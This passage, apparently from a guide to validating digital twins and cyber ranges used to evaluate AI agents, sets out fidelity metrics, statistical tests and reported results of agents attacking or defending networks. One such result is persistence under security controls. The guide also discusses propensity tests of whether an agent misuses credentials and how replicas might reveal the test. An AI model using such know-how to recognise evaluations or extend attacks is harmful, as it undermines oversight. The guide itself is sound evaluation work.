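For the capability claim, they could give a weight of 1 to every connection on a route from the maintenance account to payroll and 0 to the rest. If six connections qualify and the twin has five of them, weighted recall is 83%. This still overstates the match, because an attacker needs every step of a route, so it is better to count complete routes as well. The real network might have two and the twin none, if both routes use the missing connection.

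A route count includes only the connections the engineers listed, so it omits any route that depends on an unpublished software flaw.

### How often events happen, and how long they take

Two networks with the same connections may still be used very differently. To compare their activity, the engineers can count the events in a week's logs and calculate what share each type makes up. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such sets of shares are. Let p be an event type's share on the real network, q its share in the twin, and m the average of the two. Then, adding over all event types,

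JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

A term whose share is zero counts as zero. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the networks have no event type in common. Here is the calculation for three types of event, in a twin where nobody ever mistypes a password:

| Event | Real share, p | Twin share, q | Average, m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File opened | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 | −0.0354 | 0.0367 |
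| Successful login | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | −0.0340 | 0.0380 |
| Failed login | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.0306 | 0.0747 |

The divergence is the average of 0.0306 and 0.0747, or about 0.053. Failed logins account for 0.050 of it, so the engineers know what to repair first.

Whether 0.053 is large depends on how much the real network varies. The engineers should calculate the divergence between two ordinary weeks at the firm. If that comes to 0.004, the twin is well outside the normal range. They should also report exactly what they calculated, because some software returns the square root (0.23 here) and splitting events into finer types usually raises the result. The measure can also be used to compare agents' choices of action, and Saika and colleagues found a divergence of 0.085 between two policies.

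Rare events hardly affect the divergence, even when an attack depends on them. Suppose the twin lacks the backup server's nightly login to payroll, which the attack needs and which makes up one in 100,000 events on the real system. Its absence adds only about 0.000005 to the divergence, too little to notice. The order of events doesn't affect the divergence either. It would stay the same if the twin's whole log were shuffled so that people opened files before logging in.

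Timings need a separate comparison, and an average is not enough. A typical login might take half a second on both networks, while one in twenty takes more than eight seconds on the real one because the server is busy. An agent that gives up after five seconds would fail on those slow logins at the firm but never in the twin. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* suggests setting a tolerance for the median or the 95th percentile, the value that only the slowest 5% exceed. Its procedure is to run the same command on both networks at the same time and for equal periods. The engineers also keep the raw output and decide in advance which runs count as failures. Otherwise, they might discard a timeout in the twin as a glitch but keep one on the real network as genuine.

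### Doing the same job in both networks

Testers can check the order of events directly by running the same job in the replica and the real system and comparing the steps. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that a replica allows the same actions as realistic software, that those actions change the system in the same way, and that the agent observes the same results.

Two traces (records of what happened, in order) rarely line up exactly, because one system starts late or takes an extra step. Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, adapted an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. It pairs similar entries without changing their order, and it leaves a gap where one trace contains something that the other lacks. Applied to the installation of one update at Calder Freight, it might produce this:

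| Real network | Twin |
|---|---|
| Log in | Log in |
| Check the version | Check the version |
| Download the update | Download the update |
| Installation refused | (gap) |
| Ask for approval | (gap) |
| Receive approval | (gap) |
| Install the update | Install the update |
| Restart | Restart |
| Check the new version | Check the new version |
| Log out | Log out |

The main measure is

match rate = matched entries / entries in the longer trace,

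which is 7/10, or 70%. To choose between possible alignments, the algorithm gives each one a score. With the settings that Muñoz and colleagues recommend, a perfect match earns 1 point, opening a gap costs 1 point, and each further entry in the same gap costs 0.1. This alignment scores 7 − 1 − 0.2 = 5.8. Three separate gaps would have cost 3 points, so the algorithm groups missing entries together where it can. The engineers then see one missing block, which here suggests that the agent's permissions are too wide in the twin.

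Muñoz and colleagues tested the method on four machines, including a university lift and a commercial simulator of it. They recorded the acceleration of both on a trip from the fourth floor to the ground and back. The simulator matched 94% of the lift's trace, a cruder model 83%, and random noise only 22%, so the match rate distinguishes good twins from bad ones. They also measured how far apart the matched entries were. When they added abnormal movements to the lift's trace, the match rate fell to 75%, but the distances stayed the same. The distances cover only matched entries, so a small distance means little unless the match rate is high.

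Long uneventful periods can also cause the algorithm to leave important events unmatched. The lift changed speed only about 10% of the time, and at first the algorithm gave so much weight to matching the stretches of constant speed that it left two of the four bursts of acceleration unpaired. Giving those stretches very little weight corrected this. Server logs have the same problem, because thousands of "service running" lines will match perfectly whether or not the one important line does.

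As a rough guide, Muñoz and colleagues treat a match rate below 90% as too poor to use and one above 95% as generally good enough, though they leave the threshold to the user. These figures come from ordinary engineering practice, and nothing shows that they suit computer networks. If Calder Freight's job had 100 steps and the twin lacked only the three that concern the refusal, the twin would match 97% and pass, even though the propensity test is about what the agent does when somebody refuses it permission.

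The method also tolerates delays, which helps only when the delays don't matter. If an account locks immediately at the firm but after 30 seconds in the twin, the steps still align perfectly, even though an attacker in the twin has an extra half minute to guess passwords. For simulations of physical systems, *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* favors comparing the two systems at the same moment, because short-lived changes matter there. To check timing as well, the engineers can align the steps first and then compare how long each one took.

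### Training a classifier to tell the logs apart

So far, the engineers have compared only features that they thought to list. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, can find differences that nobody listed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label each real log segment 0 and each twin segment 1, with equal numbers of both.
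2. Shuffle the segments and set some aside for testing.
3. Train the classifier on the rest.
4. Calculate its accuracy on the test segments, which is the number it sorts correctly divided by the total, n.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets of logs are indistinguishable, the classifier's accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of test segments. With 400 segments, that is 2.5 percentage points, and a classifier that only guessed would exceed about 54% in one trial out of twenty. The calculation assumes that the segments are independent, so pieces of the same login session should not appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the session rather than a difference between the replica and the real system.

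Calder Freight's classifier might score 100% only because every machine name in the twin begins with "TW". The names don't affect whether an attack works, so for the capability claim the engineers can delete them from the logs and retrain the classifier. Lamp and colleagues similarly kept network addresses out of their classifier's inputs so that it would learn how people behave rather than memorise particular devices. If the accuracy of Calder's classifier drops to 71% after retraining, the engineers look for the next clue it relies on and decide whether that one matters to the claim.

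Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that with many classifiers, one can see which features they rely on. Lamp and colleagues checked this using SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Their classifier examined each day minute by minute, and each feature was the most important at some minute. A builder may therefore have to correct many small differences rather than one large one. One of the three most influential features overall was the number of bytes the monitoring equipment missed. This number depends on the equipment as well as the users, so the engineers should record both networks with the same sensor and settings.

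A score near 50% doesn't prove that the logs match. In simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that tests based on a classifier's accuracy were less likely to detect a difference than statistical tests designed for the purpose. Using fewer segments also makes a difference easier to miss. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would exceed the 54% mark in about 64% of trials with 400 test segments. With 100 segments the mark is higher, and the classifier would exceed it in only about 26% of trials. The test also can't detect a trust relationship that nobody used while the sensor was recording, however many segments it has.

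If a program can tell the replica's logs from the real system's, that doesn't show whether the agent under test would recognise the replica, because the agent reads different data.

### Tests with known answers

A replica's logs can look right even when an attack can't work in it. *ScenarioForge* (2026), which turns a language model's proposals into cyber exercises, addresses this problem. The model may propose unavailable software or incompatible versions, and an expert's judgment that a scenario is realistic doesn't show that it will run. *ScenarioForge* therefore checks the exercise after deploying it.

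The failure rate can be high. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that combines single vulnerabilities into networks where an attacker has to get through several machines in turn. AI agents then attempted the complete attack on each network, and the system kept only the networks where the attack succeeded. Only 1,148 networks (62.4%) passed, even though the system had chosen components that seemed compatible. Some of the rejected networks may have been sound but too difficult for the agents, so this selection could make the collection easier.

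Replicas that once worked can also break. A change in Kali Linux, a version of Linux supplied with hacking tools, made many tests impossible to solve, according to *Configuration Validation* in the documentation for Inspect Cyber, AISI's software for building cyber tests. Anyone who ran those tests without checking them would have blamed the agent for the failures. Inspect Cyber can run a prepared solution and score the result in the normal way, so the check covers the scoring as well as the network. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a set of hacking challenges, comes with prepared solutions for this purpose.

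Calder Freight needs at least three such tests. The expected answers can come from a penetration test last year, in which specialists made an authorised attempt to break in.

| Test | Expected result | If the twin gives a different result |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that should work: use the maintenance account to read the scripts on a shared drive | Success | The twin is too strict, or something is broken |
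| An attack that should fail: try six wrong passwords, then the right one | The account locks after the fifth attempt | The twin is too easy to attack |
| A complete solution: follow the specialists' route to payroll and copy a marked dummy record | Every step works, and the scoring program registers the copy | An agent's failure would mean nothing |

The attack that should fail is easy to forget. A twin with no working defences would pass the other two tests perfectly.

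A range without a planted route, such as Zero Energy, has no complete solution to run. Its builders can still check the parts, for example by confirming that a valid password opens the right service and that each security product blocks a harmless test file. Passing these tests doesn't show that a route exists, but it rules out some trivial reasons for failure. With a twin, the specialists' route may be one of several, so a twin that passes can still lack the route the agent would have used at the firm.

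### Weighting the differences by the claim

These checks will give the engineers a long list of differences. For each claim, they should go through the list and ask whether each difference could change the result, and in which direction.

| Difference | Capability claim: can the agent copy payroll overnight? | Propensity claim: will it use an employee's password? |
|---|---|---|
| The backup server can't log in to payroll | Could turn a success into a failure, so repair it | No effect |
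| The installation is never refused | Makes the attack slightly easier | Removes the situation under test, so repair it |
| Nobody mistypes a password | No effect, because nobody watches the alerts at night | Probably none |
| Machine names begin with "TW" | No effect | May reveal the test, and is cheap to change |
| Logins are never slow | Makes the attack faster, though rarely by enough to matter in 14 hours | Removes one reason for the agent to look for a shortcut |

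Averaging the scores would be a mistake. If five checks each gave 95% and the route count gave zero, the average would be 79%, which sounds tolerable even though the attack can't succeed in the twin. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, the twin can't yet support the capability claim at all. A poor score for mistyped passwords wouldn't count against the claim, because the claim doesn't depend on them.

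Under this rule, people still have to decide which evidence a claim needs, and that is the hardest judgement. In the wireless-network experiment by Tao and colleagues, accurate traffic predictions were a poor guide to the quality of the resulting agents, which suggests that people shouldn't choose the evidence by asking which features look most realistic. When the engineers are unsure whether a difference matters, they can change it in the twin, repeat the test and see whether the result changes.

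### When the real system may only be observed

If an owner will not let anyone run even a harmless job on their network, engineers can still compare inventories and connections from exported settings, and use recorded traffic to compare events and train a classifier. Lamp and colleagues copied a university's traffic to a separate sensor, which added nothing to the network they were measuring. Tao and colleagues recorded what a wireless network did under its usual rules, without trying any extra actions.

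Comparing how the replica and the real system respond to actions is harder. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a digital twin as correct if, for every sequence of actions, it produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the real system would. The paper shows that no number of records from ordinary operation can establish this without further assumptions, because nobody sees what would have happened if the staff had acted differently.

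Suppose a scheduling program at Calder Freight sometimes freezes. Technicians restarted it in 80% of cases, and it worked again within five minutes in 90% of those. In the other 20% they reinstalled it, often because the user had described a more serious problem over the phone. The log doesn't include the phone call. Statisticians call such a hidden influence on both the action and the outcome unmeasured confounding. A replica in which restarting works 90% of the time would seem to match perfectly, but if restarting would have failed in all the reinstalled cases, its true success rate across all freezes is 72%.

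Although the records can't prove the twin right, they can prove it wrong. Cornish and colleagues build on a method that assumes the worst and then the best about every case in which the staff did something else. If s is the share of cases in which they took the action and r is its success rate in those cases, the true success rate must lie between

s × r and s × r + (1 − s).

Here the limits are 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and 72% + 20% = 92%. A twin in which restarting always works is therefore wrong, regardless of what the technicians heard on the phone. A twin in which restarting works 85% of the time passes the check but could still be wrong. The engineers must also allow for chance. With 500 recorded freezes, the inequality that Cornish and colleagues use for this raises the upper limit to about 97.5% at the 95% confidence level, which still rules out a rate of 100%.

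The check becomes weaker as the action becomes rarer. If the technicians had restarted the program in only 5% of cases, the limits would be 4.5% and 99.5%, and almost any twin would pass. The firm could get better evidence by tossing a coin to choose between restarting and reinstalling whenever either would do, because the phone call would then no longer influence the choice. Some parts of a network don't need this. A firewall's decision follows from its rules and the request it receives, so an exact copy of the rules running on the same software version is good evidence of what it will do.

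For an attack that has never happened at the firm, s is zero and the limits are 0% and 100%. More ordinary logs won't show how the real network would respond to it. If the owner still forbids any test on the network, the engineers could ask for a retired office laptop with its settings intact, disconnect it from everything, and run the relevant known-answer tests on both the laptop and its copy in the twin.

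## Testing whether results transfer

Calder Freight's twin could pass every check so far and still give the wrong answer about what an agent would achieve in the real network, because the checks compare only the networks themselves. A difference too small to affect any of the scores may decide whether an attack works. The direct test is to run the same agent in the twin and in a more realistic system, then compare the results.

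Engineers can test a simulation against an emulation, or an emulation against a few real machines, without using the live network. Hicks and colleagues mention an attempt by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, to move an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware. The attempt had some success but took a lot of engineering. Each test covers only one step towards reality, so an agent that works on virtual machines may still fail on a live network.

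### The same jobs in both systems

The comparison works best if the engineers give the agent the same jobs in both systems, with the same instructions, tools and time limit. Suppose Calder Freight's maintenance agent attempts 20 routine jobs and completes 18 in the twin but only 11 on the real network. The twin overstates the agent's success rate by 35 percentage points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in simulation, calls this average difference the mean bias error.

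To judge whether the gap could be luck, the engineers need to look at the jobs that the agent completed on only one of the two networks. Let b be the number it completed only in the twin, and c the number it completed only on the real network. If the two networks were equally hard, each of these jobs would be equally likely to count towards b or c. Three combinations of b and c fit the totals of 18 and 11. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction (the exact form of McNemar's test).

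| Completed only in the twin (b) | Completed only on the real network (c) | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |

All three splits have the same totals, but a split of 9 to 2 falls just short of the usual 5% standard for evidence of a difference, while the other two meet it. The engineers should therefore publish the result of each pair as well as the two success rates. Twenty pairs are also too few to measure the overstatement precisely. With a split of 8 to 1, its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

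If the agent keeps notes between jobs, it may do better the second time it does a job, so the order of the runs can distort the comparison. The engineers can clear its notes between runs, or have it do half the jobs in the twin first and the other half on the real network first.

They should also compare why the agent failed. It might fail nine jobs in each network, but misread the instructions in the twin and lack permissions in the firm's network. The equal scores would then be a coincidence, and fixing the permissions would make them differ.

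### Changing one feature at a time

Paired runs can show that two systems give different results, but the systems may differ in many features. To find the cause, engineers can change one feature of the replica, keep everything else the same and repeat the test. Barbieri and colleagues did this with log formats, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues with defending agents.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 128 tasks with the target machine's own security controls off and on. These controls included checks on software signatures and rules about what may run. The agents started with limited access to a machine that an attacker had already broken into. They had to keep that access after the testers cancelled the original login, restarted services or rebooted the machine.

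| Model | Solved, controls off | Solved, controls on | Share of successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 52 | 14 | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 13 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 | 29% |

A range without these controls would have put the models in the right order, apart from a tie at the top, but overstated their success rates three to four times. Subtracting a fixed number of points would be a poor correction, because the losses ranged from 13 to 30 points. The proportional losses were much more alike. (All these rates are higher than for a single attempt, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt would solve 27% of tasks by that rule.)

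The kind of failure changed too. On the benchmark's main tasks, the models most often had trouble getting the operating system to use a file they had written correctly. With the controls on, they often treated a blocked command as an ordinary error and kept retrying it with small changes. Tests on undefended machines alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only together. Suppose Calder Freight's twin lacks both a file containing an administrator's password and the backup server that accepts it. Adding either one alone makes no difference to the attack, but adding both opens a route to payroll. Testing every combination of five such features would take 32 set-ups, compared with 6 for the original twin and five single changes. A sensible compromise is to test only combinations of features on the same route.

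### Whether the better agent stays better

A firm that wants to choose between agents can accept inflated scores as long as the best agent in the replica is also the best in the real system. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

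Chen and colleagues also gave their five models 203 tasks on single machines and 65 tasks that spanned several machines. Here the single-machine tasks can stand in for a simple replica, and the multi-machine tasks for a more realistic network.

| Model | Single machine (rank) | Several machines (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% (1) | 29.2% (1) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% (2) | 18.5% (3) | 1 |
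| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 37.9% (3) | 16.9% (4) | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% (4) | 27.7% (2) | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% (5) | 10.8% (5) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Five agents can finish in only 120 possible orders, and 14 of those give 0.7 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The correlation would have to be 0.9 or higher to occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

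The correlation also counts a swap between two nearly equal agents the same as a swap between two that are far apart. Robotics researchers therefore often add the mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, they look at the other agents that the replica ranked on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in score on the real system. They then average these values over all agents. In this example, the single-machine tasks wrongly ranked GLM-5.2 below Claude Sonnet 5 (a real difference of 9.2 points) and DeepSeek-V4-pro (10.8 points). The five agents' values are 0, 9.2, 10.8, 10.8 and 0, which average about 6 points.

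Even an accurate overall ranking can hide differences that matter to a particular firm. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 solved almost the same number of the multi-machine tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the agent worked through a central management system (40.0% against 22.5%), and GLM-5.2 did better when the agent had to pass through a chain of machines (46.7% against 13.3%).

Robotics has more paired data than security because a robot arm's failures in testing do little harm. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of five robot-control models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the ranking of the models matched the real robot's exactly when the researchers varied the wording of the instructions, but was uncorrelated with it (ρ = 0) when they varied how the scene looked.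 On the real robot, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, followed by changes in layout. Only one simulator, REALM, reproduced that pattern, and its rankings were also the most accurate, with an average ρ of 0.70. The researchers ran each combination only five times on the real robot, so some of the disagreement may be noise. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across eight models and finds that agreement improved with more trials.

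A high correlation may also come from differences between tasks rather than between agents. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates ρ over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are much harder than others in both the simulator and the real world, ρ can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly on every task. The paper therefore also reports rank violations for individual tasks. Calder Freight should likewise calculate the correlation separately for each kind of job.

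### From one simulator to another

Moving an agent between two simulators is safe and takes few resources, but it can only show whether the agent depends on the details of one of them. In Saika and colleagues' test of October 2026, the policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that relied on a hand-built translation alone fell from 99.1% in CyberWheel to 47.4% in NetSecGame, and the version with aligned inputs fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. The paper presents this as a 70% reduction in the gap, from 51.7 points to 15.3, but the gap shrank because the aligned policy did worse than the other policy in CyberWheel. It did no better in NetSecGame, the new environment.

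Both policies did carry over something useful. Random actions won 0.2% of attempts in NetSecGame, and a policy without the hand-built translation won 13.5%.

Alignment mattered much more in CyberBattleSim, a less similar simulator in which the agent had to take over eight machines. Without alignment, the translated policy won none of its attempts and did almost nothing, because the same position in its input now represented something else. With alignment, it won all 20. That difference is far too large to be luck, but every attempt used the same chain-shaped network, so the result is weak evidence about other layouts.

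The paper's third result, a divergence of 0.085, isn't evidence of success on real software. The paper's summary refers to emulated virtual machines, but the paper defers full emulation results to future work. The researchers sorted actions into five types and compared how often a transferred policy and a reference policy for another environment, NASim, used each type in winning runs. The figure doesn't measure the order of the actions, their targets or how often the policy won. The original CyberWheel policy, which the paper lists with no wins, scored almost as well, with a divergence of 0.111, so the measure can't show that an attack transfers.

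### From a simulator to 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026) provides stronger evidence because the agents had to defend running machines. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, trained them in a simulator and tested them on a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. The network had 37 virtual machines. The earlier studies the paper reviews also trained and tested defenders on running networks, but each used fewer than ten hosts.

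Each session lasted two hours, about as long as the automated attacker needed to reach its goals when nobody interfered. In the "guided" setting, the attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server. In the "exploratory" setting, it chose machines more randomly and had more kinds of attack available. In some sessions, simulated staff sent email and opened files. The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

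The score combined penalties for the harm done by the attack and the disruption caused by the defence. An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each time step, the penalty was 7 points for a compromised payroll server, 5 for one the defender had shut down, and 2.5 for one it had cut off.

The researchers compared two learned policies, a hand-written rule that acted on every alert, and a defender that did nothing. The learned policies differed only in their training. One was trained with simulator alerts that were always right, and the other with 1% false alarms added and 1% of the real signs hidden. Five people experienced in reading logs also defended the network for one session each, always with simulated staff present. The table gives average total costs, so lower is better.

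| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned from noisy alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

The policy trained on noisy alerts beat the hand-written rule in all four conditions, while the policy trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule in all four. Training in the simulator was therefore worthwhile only when the simulator included a small amount of error. The noisy-alert policy's advantage is clearest against the guided attacker. Against the exploratory attacker, its costs varied widely between sessions, and each average comes from only seven or eight sessions.

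False alarms were the main problem for every automated defender that acted. When the researchers ran the network without an attacker, the average chance of a false alert for each sign of attack was 1.7% per time step without simulated staff and 3.3% with them, compared with 1% in training. Adding staff raised the noisy-alert policy's cost by 81% against the guided attacker but by only 11% against the exploratory one. Testing against only one attacker would have given a misleading estimate of how much simulated staff matter.

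The people handled false alarms much better. Against the guided attacker, their defensive actions disrupted far less work, with an average penalty of 815 points compared with 4,157 for the noisy-alert policy, though they let the attacker do somewhat more damage (2,141 points against 1,655). Five sessions are too few to measure the difference precisely. The people also worked from the monitoring system's own dashboard, while the policies received a simplified record, so part of the advantage may come from better information.

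Against the guided attacker, doing nothing incurred a lower penalty than any automated defence, but this result depends on how the score weighs attacks against disruption. If each attack point counted k times as much, then with staff present the penalty would be 1,655k + 4,157 for the noisy-alert policy and 2,883k for doing nothing. These are equal when k is about 3.4, so a company that gives attacks more weight than that could reasonably choose the noisy-alert policy.

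So a policy that had never trained on the virtual machines could defend them better than a simple rule, but not yet well enough to be useful. The paper does not give the same policies' scores in the simulator, so readers cannot calculate how much performance the policies lost in moving to the virtual machines. The experiments also varied the network by removing some machines at random, which had no significant effect on any defender. This was a mild test because only three machines were eligible for removal.

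Tests of transfer can easily go wrong, as the researchers' list of mishaps shows. For several rounds, a fault made the attacker ineffective, but the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well. After that, they ran the attacker alone at the start of each day to check that it still worked. Simulated staff also switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. Throughout the final tests, the machine where the attacker started had no working sensor, and a warning about connections between parts of the network never reached the defenders. These faults probably made the learned policies look worse than they would have with the alerts they had trained on.

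### What a live network can show

Even a large emulation contains only what somebody installed in it, apart from accidents. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a network that had grown over years of ordinary use, a university's computer science network with about 8,000 hosts. Gray Swan, a company that took part, identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities in the network, starting with a student's access. The researchers scored up to ten hours of each participant's work, giving more points for vulnerabilities that were serious or technically difficult.

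ARTEMIS, the study's own agent, uses a supervising model to direct many others. Its better version submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional who scored 111.4. The models used are now well over a year old, so the scores don't show what current agents can do.

The comparison with Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, is likely to stay useful for longer. The researchers ran the model GPT-5 in two harnesses, ARTEMIS and a simpler one called CyAgent. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the challenges and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent scored 19.4. Someone choosing between them based on the Cybench results would have expected almost no difference. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for the full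 ten, an ability that short challenges don't test.

A live network also contains flaws that the builder of a replica could not copy, because nobody knew about them. The professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, most of which were found by only one or two people. Some depended on old equipment. One outdated server's page would not load in modern browsers, so the professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS broke in from the command line. Eight of the ten professionals took control of some Windows machines through a remote-control page, while ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface and reported only minor faults. A replica with clean, up-to-date servers would probably have hidden both differences.

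The researchers then checked why ARTEMIS had missed four of the professionals' findings. When they gave it hints of varying detail, it found each vulnerability at least once. This suggests that ARTEMIS mostly had trouble noticing the flaws among everything else on the network, and much less trouble exploiting them. A small replica makes the flaws easier to notice.

The test also differed from a real attack. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which made the attackers' work easier. The time limit made it harder, since a professional test normally takes one to two weeks. There were too few participants for meaningful significance tests. The researchers had the vulnerabilities repaired before publication, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions, which would be possible in a replica.

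A researcher watched each agent throughout and could kill its process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. Calder Freight could take the same precautions in a test on its real network, with a dummy record as the target instead of the payroll.

### Chance inside the replica, and mismatch with reality

Most published results come from a few runs in one replica, so readers need to know how much those runs prove. If an agent's true success rate in the replica is q, the chance that it succeeds 12 times in a row is q^12. This falls to 5% when

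q = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78.

Twelve successes in twelve runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate in the replica is at least 78%. For an agent that never misbehaves in 50 runs, the same reasoning gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058,

so its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 5.8%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 6%.) If Calder Freight's maintenance agent met 200 such temptations a year, a rate of 5.8% would mean about 12 incidents. Some software reports two-sided intervals instead, which are 74% to 100% for 12 of 12 and 0% to 7.1% for 0 of 50.

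Such an interval accounts only for chance variation between runs of the same agent in the same replica, not for differences between the replica and the real system. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 1,200 of 1,200 runs on Zero Energy instead of 12 of 12, the lower limit would have risen from 78% to 99.75%, but every run would still have benefited from the same router mistake. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent.

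Paired runs make it possible to include the mismatch in the estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones:

estimated real success = average over many replica runs + average of (real result − replica result) over the pairs.

Suppose Calder Freight's agent completes 88% of 500 further jobs in the twin. In the 20 pairs, the twin overstated success by 35 points, so the estimate for the real network is 53%. The 500 jobs make the 88% fairly precise, but the correction still comes from only 20 pairs and could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. It helps little when the simulator poorly predicts which individual trials will succeed. They also warn that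 the 20 to 30 real trials common in robotics are too few to compare two policies reliably.

The jobs run on the real network must be a random sample of all the jobs the estimate covers. If the engineers run only the safest 20 there, the correction may be wrong for the riskier ones. The engineers have no real result to pair with the twin's for the overnight theft of the payroll database, because the firm will not let the agent attempt it on the real system. They can still calculate an interval for the agent's success rate in the twin, but they have to describe separately how the real result might differ, using what they know about the differences between the two networks.

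## Deciding whether to accept a replica, and when to check it again

To decide whether to believe a result, Calder Freight's engineers should record how large each difference between the replica and the target system is, which way it pushes the result, what evidence they have for that direction, and whether its largest plausible effect would reverse the conclusion. A list of differences alone isn't enough, because every replica differs from its target.

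Simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether faults in a replica could change a test's result. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes ran two unnamed models on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking challenges. Model E solved about 67.5% and Model F 56.5%. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test machines, such as missing files, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. If the faults had caused all of those failures, Model E would have solved about 72% on working machines and Model F about 74%, reversing their ranking.

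The ranking is probably still correct, because the faults would need to explain at least 84% of the affected failures to change it, and the tasks could still be solved in other ways. This calculation is rough because the scores and the fault counts come from runs with slightly different settings. Even if the ranking is right, both scores may well be too low.

### Three verdicts

A result carries over to the real system if no remaining mismatch could reverse it, or if an engineer has confirmed that the real system matches the replica in everything the result depends on. The five-step chain that AISI found in its staging copy carried over because the production platform had the same settings.

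A test result can serve as a bound only if every mismatch that could change it pushes it in the same direction. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how much of a capability shown in one context will appear in another. A success in the replica therefore sets a lower bound on what the agent can do, but not necessarily on what it would achieve on a particular company's network.

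A test result is no evidence about the target system if a mismatch between the replica and the target could reverse it and nobody knows which way that mismatch biases the result. The same is true if large mismatches bias the result in opposite directions. The conclusion may still be true, but the engineers have no more reason to believe it than before the test.

### Calder Freight's fidelity statement

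A fidelity statement is a short record, published with a result, of how the replica differs from the target system and what those differences imply. It should include the share of hosts that are vulnerable. *PACEbench* (2025) warns against an "assumption of guilt", since a real attacker doesn't know in advance whether a given host is vulnerable.

It should also describe how isolated the replica was when someone tested it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends listing the agent's tools, credentials and outbound connections, and testing those connections before the run. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, a description based on the intended design would have wrongly listed the machines as offline.

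Here is the statement for Calder Freight's twin, after the engineers have repaired the missing payroll login and the installation that was never refused.

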